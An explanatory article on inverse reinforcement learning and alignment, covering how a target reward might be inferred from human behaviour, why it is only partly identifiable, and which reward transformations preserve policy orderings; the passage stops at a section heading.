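# Recovering an aligned reward function from human behaviour: the assumption of a perfectly aligned policy, and why the reward is hard to identify

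## Rewards, policies and the idea of working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer an agent's goals from its actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the goal, which a programmer writes as a numerical reward, and an algorithm then searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns a lot of it. This works well for chess, where a win counts 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. It works less well for most of what people want from machines, because hardly anyone can write a formula for a properly cleaned table, let alone for a considerate assistant. But people act on their goals all the time, so an observer might be able to infer those goals from what they do.

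This idea matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Suppose that a person's expectations of an AI system define a reward function, R* (whether expectations always fit that form is a separate question). The system is then aligned to the degree that its behaviour scores well under R*. If the person already behaves perfectly under R*, nobody has to write R* down, because it should be enough to watch the person and work backwards.

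### Environment, policy, reward, value, regret

An environment, technically a Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so anything from the past that still matters has to be part of the state. A policy π is a rule for acting that gives the probability π(a | s) that the agent takes action a in state s. A reward function R assigns a number, R(s, a, s′), to each step.

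The discount factor sets the price of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for nine tenths of the same reward now, and a reward two steps away for 0.81 of it. The value of a policy is the discounted total that it earns on average, where R₀ is the reward at the first step, R₁ at the next, and so on:

J(π) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask for slightly more: an optimal policy must pick a best action in every state, including states that it would never reach. "Best" here refers to the value of an action, which is what the agent can expect from taking that action now and acting optimally ever after:

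Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ], with the maximum taken over the next action a′

Regret measures how far a policy falls short. It is the value of the best available policy minus the value of the policy in question, with R* as the yardstick for both:

regret(π) = max J(π′) − J(π), with the maximum taken over all policies π′

A hungry person can eat a biscuit now, which brings reward a and ends the episode, or wait one step for no reward and then eat a meal, which brings reward b. If a = 1, b = 2 and γ = 0.9, the biscuit is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Waiting is therefore optimal, and the policy of taking the biscuit has a regret of 0.8. Choosing by coin toss earns 1.4 on average and has a regret of 0.4.

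### The inverse problem

Stuart Russell (1998) posed the inverse problem in a three-page conference paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Two years later he and Andrew Ng formalised it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. An observer who knows the environment and sees optimal behaviour has to find the reward function behind it. Ng and Russell gave two algorithms for an observer who knows the person's whole policy, and a third for the more realistic case where the observer has seen only a limited number of episodes. They intended the approach for finding out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising, and for letting a machine learn a skill from an expert.

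In the biscuit example, the forward problem is to work out from a, b and γ that the person should wait, while the inverse problem is to infer a and b after seeing the person wait. If the person is acting optimally, 0.9b must be at least as large as a. This narrows down what the person's goals could be, but many pairs of values for a and b satisfy it.

Economists call this kind of reasoning revealed preference, which treats people's choices as evidence of what they prefer. Preferences are harder to infer from choices that unfold over time, because those choices also depend on what people expect to happen. Someone who picks an apple over a pear reveals something about their taste in fruit, but someone who waits for a meal is also relying on a forecast that the meal will come. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) trace how economists built models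 for such choices in the 1980s, more than a decade before the machine-learning work, and arrived at much the same mathematics. An even earlier forerunner, from control theory, is Rudolf Kalman's 1964 paper on when a linear control system counts as optimal. Ng and Russell tested their algorithms on simple problems, but by 2024 Barnes and colleagues had fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips in Google Maps, the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of.

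Developers now use a version of the same inference to help train language models. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Developers first train a model to reproduce good example answers. People then repeatedly choose the better of two answers, and the developers fit a reward r under which the probability of choosing answer 1 over answer 2 is 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)). Reinforcement learning then trains the model to give answers with a high reward. Some developers also train on principles written in prose. Each human comparison of two answers is an observed choice between two actions, and Zeng and colleagues show that fitting a reward to these choices is the two-action case of inverse reinforcement learning.

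### Why not simply copy the behaviour?

If the person already behaves perfectly, a machine could learn their policy directly from pairs of states and actions, as in imitation learning. Recovering the reward can therefore seem unnecessary.

Copying a person's habit can fail when the setting changes. Suppose the kitchen slows down and the meal now takes twenty steps to arrive. Waiting is then worth 0.9²⁰ × 2, or about 0.24, so the biscuit is the better choice. A machine that copied the person's habit still waits, with a regret of about 0.76, while one that knows a, b and γ can work out that it should take the biscuit. Saurabh Arora and Prashant Doshi write in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that even a change in how noisy the environment is will probably make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function carries over and at most needs extending to new states.

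Copying can go wrong in the original setting too. A copied policy that strays slightly from the demonstrations reaches states they never covered, makes more mistakes there, and strays further. Zeng and colleagues cite a bound on the resulting regret that grows with the square of the number of steps.

Economists want to estimate preferences for the same reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily and has hardly varied the tax, so past purchases give little idea of what a lower rate would do. Rawat and Rust describe how a team that included Rust estimated the preferences of Danish car owners under the old tax, then computed how the same people would behave under other rates. The model predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. This is only a prediction, and field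 experiments give better evidence that such models can be trusted. Rawat and Rust point to two studies in which a model estimated on the control group alone accurately predicted how the treated group changed its behaviour.

A second reason for wanting the reward is to do better than the person. Chess programs that had the reward and practised against themselves went on to beat the strongest human players, which a program that only copies human games would be unlikely to do. But if the person is optimal, a machine in the same environment with the same actions cannot do better. A machine can do better only if it has abilities that the person lacks (it can serve the meal at once, say) or if the person makes mistakes, in which case the person's behaviour was not perfectly aligned.

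The third reason is that people can read a reward and object to it. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, point out that training a language model to reproduce expert answers produces no explicit objective to inspect. Their method, PARED, describes each answer by eight features, including topic, length, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. A simple classifier learns to tell the expert's answers from the model's own, and its confidence that an answer came from the expert becomes the reward. Anyone can look up how much each feature contributes to the reward.

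They tried this on a small model with 4,000 demonstrations, which another language model had written for adult and child readers. After training only to copy the demonstrations, the model beat its original version in 79.0% of the comparisons that had a winner. Further training on the inferred reward raised that to 85.8%, while further training on the bare helpfulness and harmlessness scores lowered it to 73.8%. So the demonstrations held information about how to weigh the features that the model had not learned by copying. Training on the inferred reward without the copying stage reached only 72.1%, so it could not replace copying. The inferred reward is readable, but it measures resemblance to the demonstrator, and an answer can resemble an expert's without serving the expert's purpose.

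### Imitating a person and learning what the person wants

That gap separates two uses of inverse reinforcement learning which call for quite different standards.

In the first, the reward is a tool for reproducing good behaviour, and any reward that does the job will do. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how far one can get on these terms. Their algorithm ends with a policy that performs close to the expert's level, by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. The trick is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of a situation, such as a car's speed or its distance from the next car, with unknown weights w. The value of a policy is then

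J(π) = w · μ(π)

where μ(π) lists the discounted total of each feature that the policy accumulates on average. If the machine's totals match the expert's, the two policies have the same value whatever the weights are. The machine never needs to know w.

In the second use, the goal is to learn the reward itself. Someone who wants an AI system to pursue a person's goals in situations where that person has never acted needs the right reward or something close to it. Skalse and Abate make the same distinction. They say that whether the inferred preferences are the demonstrator's real ones does not fundamentally matter for imitation, but is essential for understanding an agent's motives.

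The biscuit example shows how the first kind of success can hide a failure of the second kind. Suppose an observer of the waiting person settles on a = 0 and b = 1. In the original kitchen, a machine that optimises this reward waits, just as the person does, so the reward works perfectly for imitation. In the slow kitchen the machine still waits, because its reward gives a biscuit no value. Its regret, measured by the person's real reward, is 0.76, the same as the plain copy's. Inferring a reward was no better than copying the behaviour, because the inferred reward was wrong. The second kind of success is what matters for alignment, and a good match to observed behaviour is weak evidence of it.

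### What has to be true

Working backwards from behaviour to R* assumes that R* exists, meaning that what the person wants can be expressed as numbers attached to single steps and added up with a discount. It also assumes that the person acts optimally for R*. Researchers call the assumed link from reward to behaviour a behavioural model, and optimality is the simplest one. Skalse and Abate say it is often unrealistic, since people make mistakes and have limited information and reasoning capacity. Rawat and Rust use chess as an example, arguing that if a program beats every human, humans are evidently not perfect optimisers. Other behavioural models allow for error, but the observer then has to know what kind of error to expect, and Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever specify a completely accurate model.

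The observer also has to know the environment: which options the person had, what each was likely to lead to, and how heavily the person discounts the future. Strictly, the person has to know the environment too. Economists call this assumption rational expectations, meaning that the person's beliefs about the probabilities are correct. Rawat and Rust warn that methods which learn only from recorded transitions, without explicitly modelling the environment, also rely on this assumption.

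Now suppose the person takes the biscuit. An observer who accepts the whole chain concludes that a is at least 0.9b, meaning that this person values the biscuit at least as much as the discounted meal. But the person may have a = 1 and b = 2, as before, and have taken the biscuit because they gave in to a moment's temptation or believed the kitchen was closed.

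## Turning a person's expectations into a target reward

People seldom have a reward function in mind when they ask a machine to do something. They have expectations, for example that a robot will get to the kitchen and stay out of the flower bed on the way. If R* is to express what a person wants, something has to turn these expectations into numbers. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes how people might do this and shows that it can fail even when the expectations are simple and clear, because the person's beliefs about the environment may be wrong.

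### Expectations as limits on visits

The framework uses two versions of the environment. D^R is the real one, in which the robot acts, and D^H is what the person believes about the robot and its surroundings. They have the same states and starting point, but may differ in the available actions, where those actions lead, and the discount factor.

An expectation limits how often the robot visits a set of states. It consists of that set, a comparison sign (<, ≤, =, ≥ or >) and a number k between 0 and 1. Visits are measured by the discounted frequency x(s), which is roughly the share of its time that a policy spends in state s, with later visits counting for less. "Stay out of the flower bed" becomes x(flower bed) = 0, and "get to the kitchen" becomes x(kitchen) > 0. Mechergui and Sreedharan do not assume that people think of their expectations in this form. Frequencies are convenient because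 they determine a policy's value for a given reward. Multiplying the reward for each action in each state by the frequency with which the policy takes that action there, then adding up the results, gives the value up to a constant factor.

The person picks a reward by imagining which policies the robot might choose if given that reward in D^H, and accepts the reward if all of those policies meet every expectation. Mechergui and Sreedharan call such a reward human-sufficient. The reward is misspecified if any policy that is optimal for it in the real environment, D^R, breaks an expectation. A policy is expectation-aligned if it meets every expectation in D^R, whatever it scores on the person's reward.

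Many different rewards can fit the same expectations. Suppose the person believes that there is a clear path to the kitchen. The reward could be 1 for the kitchen and −10 for the flower bed, or 5 and −10, and both would fit. But suppose the path is slippery, and the robot has a 20% chance of landing in the flower bed on its way. Ignoring discounting, the trip is worth 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1 under the first reward and 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 3 under the second, while staying put is worth 0, so the robot would go only under the second. The person's expectations don't determine which reward is right, because the person never thought about slippery paths. A complete R* therefore contains trade-offs that the expectations don't specify, and these have to come from another source.

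### The two switches

Mechergui and Sreedharan's main example has three states. A robot stands in front of two switches. One switch takes it to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and in either end state the robot can do nothing more. The person expects the robot to reach the safe state and never the unsafe one, but wrongly believes that the left switch leads to the safe state and the right switch to the unsafe one.

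Suppose the reward attaches to pressing the switches, so that it consists of two numbers, r(left) and r(right). Then no reward that the person would accept can produce what they expect:

1. The person accepts a reward only if every policy that they think the robot might choose presses the left switch, because in D^H only that switch leads to safety.
2. They think that the robot will choose an optimal policy, so r(left) must be at least as large as r(right).
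3. The robot earns nothing in the end states, so the wiring makes no difference to the value of a press. Pressing left is therefore optimal in D^R as well.
4. In D^R the left switch leads to the unsafe state, so the reward is misspecified.

A reward with r(right) greater than r(left) would make the real robot safe, but the person would reject it because they believe it sends the robot into danger. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that it makes no sense to speak of one true reward for both models, and that this rules out methods that search for one.

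The problem arises here because the reward attaches to the switches. If the person can instead reward where the robot ends up, with 1 for the safe state and 0 for the unsafe one, the optimal robot presses left in D^H and right in D^R, and it ends up safe in both. The theorem still holds, because it establishes only that in some cases no single reward works. R* may still be workable in other cases where people are mistaken about the world. But people often write their own solution strategies into a reward, as Mechergui and Sreedharan point out, and a reward for pressing the left switch does this.

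### Asking about what the person left out

A robot could use the written reward as a clue to the person's expectations instead of trusting it. Mechergui and Sreedharan work this out for people who expect the robot to reach some states (goals) and avoid others (forbidden states). The robot knows the written reward and the person's model D^H, and it assumes that the person was picturing optimal behaviour. If some policy that is optimal in D^H passes through a state, the person cannot have meant to forbid that state. If some optimal policy misses a state, that state cannot be a goal. This leaves the robot with a list of possible goals and a list of possibly forbidden states, both of which may be too long. It looks for a policy in D^R that visits every state on the goal list and none on the forbidden list. If it finds none, it asks the person about a state that prevents such a policy ("do I need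 to avoid this?"), corrects the lists and tries again.

They tested the method on five kinds of small grid world: a movable walkway, obstacles, four connected rooms, puddles and a maze. Each came in four sizes with five random layouts, and the simulated person had a partly wrong map. The average number of questions the robot asked ranged from 1.4 in the smallest four-room grid to 14.25 in the 121-cell walkway grid. It broke no expectations, which the method guarantees. They compared this with an adapted form of inverse reward design, a 2017 method by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that treats a written reward as evidence about the intended one. The adapted version put a high reward on every possible goal and a negative one on every possibly forbidden state, then optimised the result. Depending on the grid, it broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. It took less than a second,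 while the question-asking method took up to four minutes.

The comparison was uneven because the baseline could not ask questions and the adaptation left out the original method's probabilistic inference. No people took part, and the program looked up the correct answer to each question. The biggest assumption is that the robot already knows D^H, because knowing exactly how someone is wrong about the switches is a large part of understanding them.

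*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this assumption, so that the robot needs only a set of models that the person might have. In one example, a tourist who does not know that the city has a metro asks for a route to the art museum, expecting to cross the river and walk through the centre. They do not mention the river because every route on their map crosses it. Such unavoidable states are called bottlenecks. The robot collects the bottlenecks from all the models in its set and treats them as possible unstated goals. If its own route cannot include them all, it asks the person about them. On 8-by-8 grids it needed about 3.2 questions on average, while asking about every bottleneck took 11.6 in three of the four test environments. The tests again involved no real users. The method also relies on people being able to recognise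 a goal when asked about it, which seems a fair assumption for places like a river or a city centre.

Language models could in principle ask people what they mean instead of relying on formal methods. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave small open-weight models planning problems in which the robot knew only some of the person's goals. The models saw the robot's and the person's versions of the task, as well as the person's intended plan, and had to name all the goals. None of them asked a question unprompted. Telling them to ask had mixed results. Gemma's share of fully correct answers on block-stacking problems rose from 13% to 42%, while Qwen's share on problems about planetary rovers fell from 52% to 37%, probably in part because Qwen more often added goals that the person did not have. Another language model played the person, and it sometimes gave false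 answers and sometimes just listed the goals, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well such questions would work with people.

### Ranking outcomes as the person does

Expectation alignment is a pass-or-fail standard. Measuring the degree of regret under R* requires a reward that gets trade-offs right as well as goals. Brad Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* includes trade-offs in its definition by calling a reward perfectly aligned if it ranks probability distributions over outcomes in the same order as the person does.

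The reward must correctly rank distributions over outcomes, as well as the outcomes themselves. Consider a self-driving car that can complete its trip, stay parked or crash. A reward of 10 for completing the trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing puts the three in the right order. But a trip with a 10% chance of a crash has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the reward for staying parked, even though almost anyone would rather stay parked. With these rewards, the trip scores higher whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six. For staying parked to score higher than the trip with a 10% risk, the reward for crashing would have to be below −90.

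Published rewards often fail a much easier test. Knox and four colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Of nine published reward functions for autonomous driving that allowed the comparison, seven gave the crashing car a higher score. For example, if a car gets 1 for each of four steps of progress and loses 1 for crashing, it ends up with 3, while the parked car has 0. Knox advises rewarding outcomes and letting the machine find out how to achieve them. This would also have helped the person with the two switches.

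Other definitions require less than a full ranking. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) counts a robot as aligned in a given environment if every policy that is optimal for the robot's reward is also optimal for the person's. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which makes even bad policies optimal. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sorts policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and requires that no unacceptable policy score higher than an acceptable one. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) starts from a verifier that marks each sequence of states as acceptable or catastrophic. A reward is aligned if every policy that comes close to maximising it avoids catastrophe with a probability of at least 1 − δ, for a small δ chosen in advance.

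These definitions suit different purposes. Someone who will optimise a reward once, in a known environment, needs only its best policies to be right. A full ranking is much harder to obtain, but it is useful for a robot that cannot find the best policy or will move to a new environment, because the reward must then also order imperfect policies sensibly.

### Whose beliefs should the machine use?

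In *Policy Alignment* (2018), Abram Demski disputes the assumption made so far that an AI is aligned if it has the right reward and optimises it well. He supposes that a person has a well-defined utility function (a score for each way the world could turn out) and that the AI has learned it exactly. The AI must still use its own beliefs to estimate what its actions will lead to, and the person may think those beliefs are badly wrong.

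Suppose an AI and a person share a utility function, under which a plan gains 10 if it works and loses 100 if it fails, and there is no time to test the plan. The AI is 95% sure the plan will work, so it expects 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 and goes ahead. The person thinks the chance is 50%, expects −45, and wants the AI to leave the plan alone. Demski proposes that the AI should instead choose the action with the highest expected utility according to the person's probabilities, conditional on the AI taking that action in its present state of knowledge. He calls this policy alignment. One advantage is that the AI does not have to separate what the person wants from what the person believes, which may be impossible from behaviour alone.

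In the discussion below the essay, one reader objected that an AI which knows the winning lottery numbers ought to buy the ticket, even if its owner would disapprove. Demski replied that it depends on what the owner thinks of the AI. If they consider it reliable about lottery tickets, they will approve of a policy of buying tickets in such cases, and the AI will buy one. If they have good reason to consider it unreliable, they have no reason to want it to buy one. The reader also asked how an AI tied to a person's beliefs could do better than the person. Demski answered that it can search through more plans and can rely on any method that the person trusts more than their own judgement. The reader pointed out that if the AI can win approval by explaining itself, it is aligned to something it can manipulate, a problem that seems to merit more attention than it got in the discussion.

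The two standards can require the robot to press different switches. Expectation alignment requires it to press the right-hand switch, which is safe. Policy alignment requires it to press the switch the person wants it to press, which depends on whether the person trusts the robot. A person who knows that the robot has inspected the wiring will want it to press whichever switch the wiring shows to be safe, so it presses the right-hand one. A person who thinks the robot is confused will want it to press the left-hand one, and it ends up in the unsafe state. Policy alignment does worse here only because the example stipulates that D^R is correct. In practice, the robot could be the one that has the switches reversed. Which standard is better therefore depends on how often a machine that confidently contradicts its user is right, and on how much harm its errors do.

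### Can one number hold what people want?

An R* of the usual kind gives one number for each step. Reinforcement learning researchers call the assumption behind this the reward hypothesis. It says that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what it requires. They start with a person's preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. A reward function can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

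- **Completeness:** given any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** someone who prefers A to B also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B, as long as the other 70% is the same in both cases (and likewise for any other percentage).
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
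- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step t in front of two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1.

The utility of a step t followed by a history h is then

u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

which is the familiar discounted sum, except that the discount may vary from step to step.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that people's goals always satisfy completeness, the requirement that any two outcomes can be compared. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, they point out that people may be unable to compare happiness with justice, or a walk on the beach with a breakfast. This is different from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs should switch for a pound more, while someone who cannot compare them may still be torn after the raise. A machine needs a ranking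 because it has to do something, but a reward function then supplies a ranking that the person never had, and the machine will act on it just as it acts on the person's real preferences.

Many people make choices about risk that violate independence. They prefer a certain million to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing, but they also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of a million removed from both options, so under independence people should choose the same way in both. The economist Maurice Allais published this paradox in 1953, and no assignment of utilities reproduces the pattern. Some people who see the paradox explained decide that their original choices were a mistake, so it is debatable whether a reward should reproduce them. A single reward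 can still represent ordinary caution, as David Silver and three colleagues wrote in 2021 in a passage about risk-averse utilities quoted by *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). For example, a machine that receives the square root of its final winnings will take a certain 36 (worth 6) over an even chance of 0 or 100 (worth 5).

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that continuity fails if even one outcome is so bad that no benefit makes up for any chance of it. Someone with these preferences chooses a good option over a less good one when both are safe, but switches if the good option carries any risk of the catastrophe, however small. No level of risk makes the two options equally good, so a single-number reward can't represent these preferences. Two numbers in order of priority can, with the machine first minimising the probability of the catastrophe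 and using ordinary reward only to break ties. A more common fix is a very large penalty. With a penalty of a million, a machine will accept a risk of up to about one in a million for each unit of extra reward. That may be close enough for most purposes, and it is arguably closer to what people want, because someone who took the strict priority literally would give up every pleasure in life to reduce the risk by one part in a trillion.

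Several aims can be combined into one reward by giving each a weight and adding them up. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, describe a way to find the weights. Their method shows a person two invented outcomes, such as a faster but more expensive trip and a slower but cheaper one, and asks which is better. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights, and the method picks the next question to narrow the remaining range as fast as it can. Aims that work as minimum requirements are harder to combine. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that, unlike a fixed combination of drives, these resist being merged into one number. Extra food, for instance, does not make up for a lack of sleep. According to *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), Skalse and Abate have shown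 that most tasks with several objectives, and most risk-sensitive ones, have no single reward that depends only on the current step.

The restriction to the current step causes trouble of its own. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward of this kind, and gives efficient algorithms for finding out which can. A small case shows why. A robot passes through two corridors, and the staff want it to keep to the same side in both, but do not care which. Its total reward is one number for its choice in the first corridor plus another for its choice in the second. Hence

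V(left, left) + V(right, right) = V(left, right) + V(right, left)

because both sides contain the same four numbers. But if the two consistent policies are to be optimal and the two inconsistent ones are not, the left side has to be larger. So no such reward exists. The remedy is to let the state in the second corridor record which side the robot took in the first.

A reward that may depend on the whole history can express far more. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) suggest rewarding the machine every few steps as long as its history so far is acceptable. If the machine is able to keep its history acceptable, optimal behaviour will do so. A suitable reward therefore exists, but it is little more than a list of everything acceptable, which nobody could write down. Bowling and colleagues similarly note that their first four axioms already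 guarantee a reward that depends on the full history, but that a machine with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

Despite these objections, R* is still usable as an approximation, though its quality depends on the task. It will probably work well for a delivery robot with a few measurable aims, and less well for an assistant that has to weigh honesty against kindness. A method that searches only among single-number rewards will return one in either case, so finding one is no evidence that the person's wants have that form.

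### What a person does and what they want done

R* is the reward that the AI system is supposed to pursue. Even if it can be expressed as one number per step, the person's own behaviour may not be optimal for it, because people act for themselves, and what they do for themselves is often not what they want a machine to do.

Suppose Alice makes coffee every morning and drinks it. An observer can explain this with a reward for the state in which whoever is acting has drunk coffee, or with a reward for the state in which Alice has drunk coffee. As long as Alice is acting, the two rewards are equal at every step, so the observer can't tell them apart by watching her. But a robot given the first reward would try to drink the coffee itself, while a robot given the second would bring Alice a cup.

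A rule that rewards always refer to the person works for coffee, but not in every case. When Alice locks the front door at night, she wants the door locked and does not care who does it. When she plays the piano, she wants to be the one playing, so a robot that plays the piece better has not helped, and one that nags her to practise may not have helped either. In both cases, her behaviour shows that she values something about the result, but it does not show what part she wants a machine to have in it.

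Permissions raise the same problem. Alice opens her own letters and spends her own money without asking anyone. An observer who models the robot on her behaviour will infer that both are fine to do unasked. That is correct for Alice, but she very likely expects the robot not to do either without asking. Abilities also differ. The tourist walks to the museum because they have never heard of the metro, so their walking is little evidence of whether they would mind a guide taking them there by train.

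One way around this is to watch the person do the robot's job, for example by steering the robot with a remote control. Alice will then have the robot bring her the cup and keep it away from her letters. This makes it more believable that the behaviour is optimal for R*, but only for jobs she can do well. Leike and colleagues note that demonstrations require a person to know roughly what the best behaviour is, whereas for many tasks it is easier to judge a result than to produce it. Alice may be able to tell a good translation of a contract from a bad one without being able to translate it herself, and in that case she cannot demonstrate perfectly aligned behaviour.

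## Deciding when a recovered reward is close enough

Even perfectly aligned behaviour won't reveal the exact values of R*, but the observer doesn't need them. If a biscuit is worth 1 to a person and a meal 2, a machine that uses 10 and 20 will make the same choices. The observer therefore has to decide, before inferring anything, which differences from R* are acceptable. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) does this by sorting all reward functions into classes. A recovered reward is close enough if it is in the same class as R*.

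### From the best policy to the whole ranking

A loose standard requires the recovered reward to have the same optimal policies as R*. A stricter one requires the same policy ordering, the ranking of all policies by value. The strictest requires the same ordering in every environment.

A third option for the hungry person, going without food, shows how the first two standards differ. This option is worth 0. Write a reward as (a, b), with the biscuit first and the meal second, and let R* be (1, 2). The discount factor is 0.9, as before, so waiting is worth 1.8 and the biscuit 1. Suppose the observer recovers (−1, 2), the reward of someone who dislikes biscuits. Waiting is still worth 1.8 and still the best policy, so this reward meets the loose standard. However, it ranks the biscuit below going without food. This makes no difference while the kitchen is open, but when the kitchen closes,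 a machine that optimises (−1, 2) leaves the person hungry, with a regret of 1.

A reward that ranked the policies correctly would have been safe, because closing the kitchen only removes some policies from the list and leaves the others in the same order.

The loose standard leaves an enormous amount open. Skalse and Abate describe every reward R that has the same optimal policies as R*. Pick any number ψ(s) as the new value of each state, then choose the rewards so that

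E[ R(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′) ] ≤ ψ(s)

with equality for the actions that are optimal under R*, and only for those. The other actions must fall short of ψ(s), but they can do so by any amount. In the kitchen, every pair (a, b) will do as long as 0.9b is greater than both a and 0.

Matching the policy ordering is much more demanding, partly because the ordering includes policies that act at random. The reward (0.5, 2) ranks the three options as R* does, with the meal first, then the biscuit, then nothing. But the two rewards disagree about whether the biscuit is better than a coin toss between waiting and going without. The toss is worth 0.9 under both rewards, while the biscuit is worth 1 under R* and only 0.5 under the other. To get the whole ordering right, a reward must also get the proportions right, so here the biscuit must be worth about 56% as much as waiting.

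### Three changes that leave the ordering alone

**Positive scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number, as in the change from (1, 2) to (10, 20).

**Potential shaping** moves reward between earlier and later steps. It starts from a function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number, and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential shaping adds a state's discounted Φ to the reward when the agent enters that state and subtracts Φ when the agent leaves it. Let Φ be 1 while the person is sitting at the table waiting, and 0 otherwise. Deciding to wait then earns 0.9 instead of 0, and the meal earns 1 instead of 2. Waiting is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, as before. Over a whole history, these additions and subtractions cancel except for the starting state's Φ, which no policy can affect, so the ordering of policies stays the same. Andrew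 Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999 and proved that it preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step is a special case of shaping only if the agent keeps receiving the constant forever. If the constant stops when the episode ends, the person who waits receives it one more time than the person who takes the biscuit, and this can change how the two choices are ranked.

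**Redistribution over next states** changes how the reward for an action depends on its outcome, but keeps the average the same. Suppose the kitchen serves soup or pasta with equal probability. One reward function gives 2 for either dish, and another gives 4 for soup and 0 for pasta. Both average 2, so every policy has the same value under both. Redistribution can also assign any reward to an outcome that never happens, such as this kitchen serving fish.

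Skalse and Abate (2023) proved that two rewards order policies alike in a given environment if and only if they differ by some combination of these three changes. A policy's value is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy takes each step. Each policy is therefore a point whose coordinates are these frequencies, and a reward is a direction in which value increases. All policies have the same value along some directions, so adding those directions to a reward doesn't change the ordering. Shaping and redistribution account for exactly these directions. Apart from them, two rewards that rank all the points alike must point the same way, so one is a positive multiple of the other and no fourth kind of change is possible.

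In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function consists of 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 numbers. By Skalse and Abate's count, only 10 × (4 − 1) = 30 dimensions affect the ordering of policies, and one of those is the overall scale. Two reward functions can therefore have very different numbers and still order policies the same way.

### The same ordering in every environment

If the kitchen stops making soup, the two rewards for soup and pasta are no longer equivalent. Waiting is still worth 1.8 under the first but nothing under the second, so with the second the machine takes the biscuit. Redistributing reward is harmless only under the transition probabilities used to compute the averages.

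To guard against such changes, we can require two rewards to rank all probability distributions over histories the same way, including histories that are impossible in the present environment. This is Knox's definition of a perfectly aligned reward, applied to whole histories. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards meet this requirement exactly when they differ only by scaling and shaping.

This is slightly stronger than having the same ordering of policies under all transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate give a pair of rewards under which only one action ever earns anything. Under one reward, the action earns 1 if it leads back to the same state and 0.5 if it leads to another. Under the other reward, these values are swapped. The rewards rank the two outcomes differently, but they always order policies the same way, because a policy does better under both the more it takes this action,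 whatever the transition probabilities are.

The discount factor has to stay fixed, because shaping cancels out only at the discount factor used to calculate it. With Φ = −10 at the table, the decision to wait has a reward of −9 and the meal has a reward of 12. At a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is therefore worth −9 + 0.9 × 12 = 1.8, the same as under the original reward. At 0.8, it is worth −9 + 0.8 × 12 = 0.6, which is less than the biscuit, whereas under the original reward it would be worth 1.6 and would still be the best choice.

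A machine that will work in many environments needs something like the strictest standard. But Skalse and Abate use the ordering in a single environment for most of their work, because the usual methods cannot guarantee more from behaviour observed in one environment.

### From pass or fail to a distance

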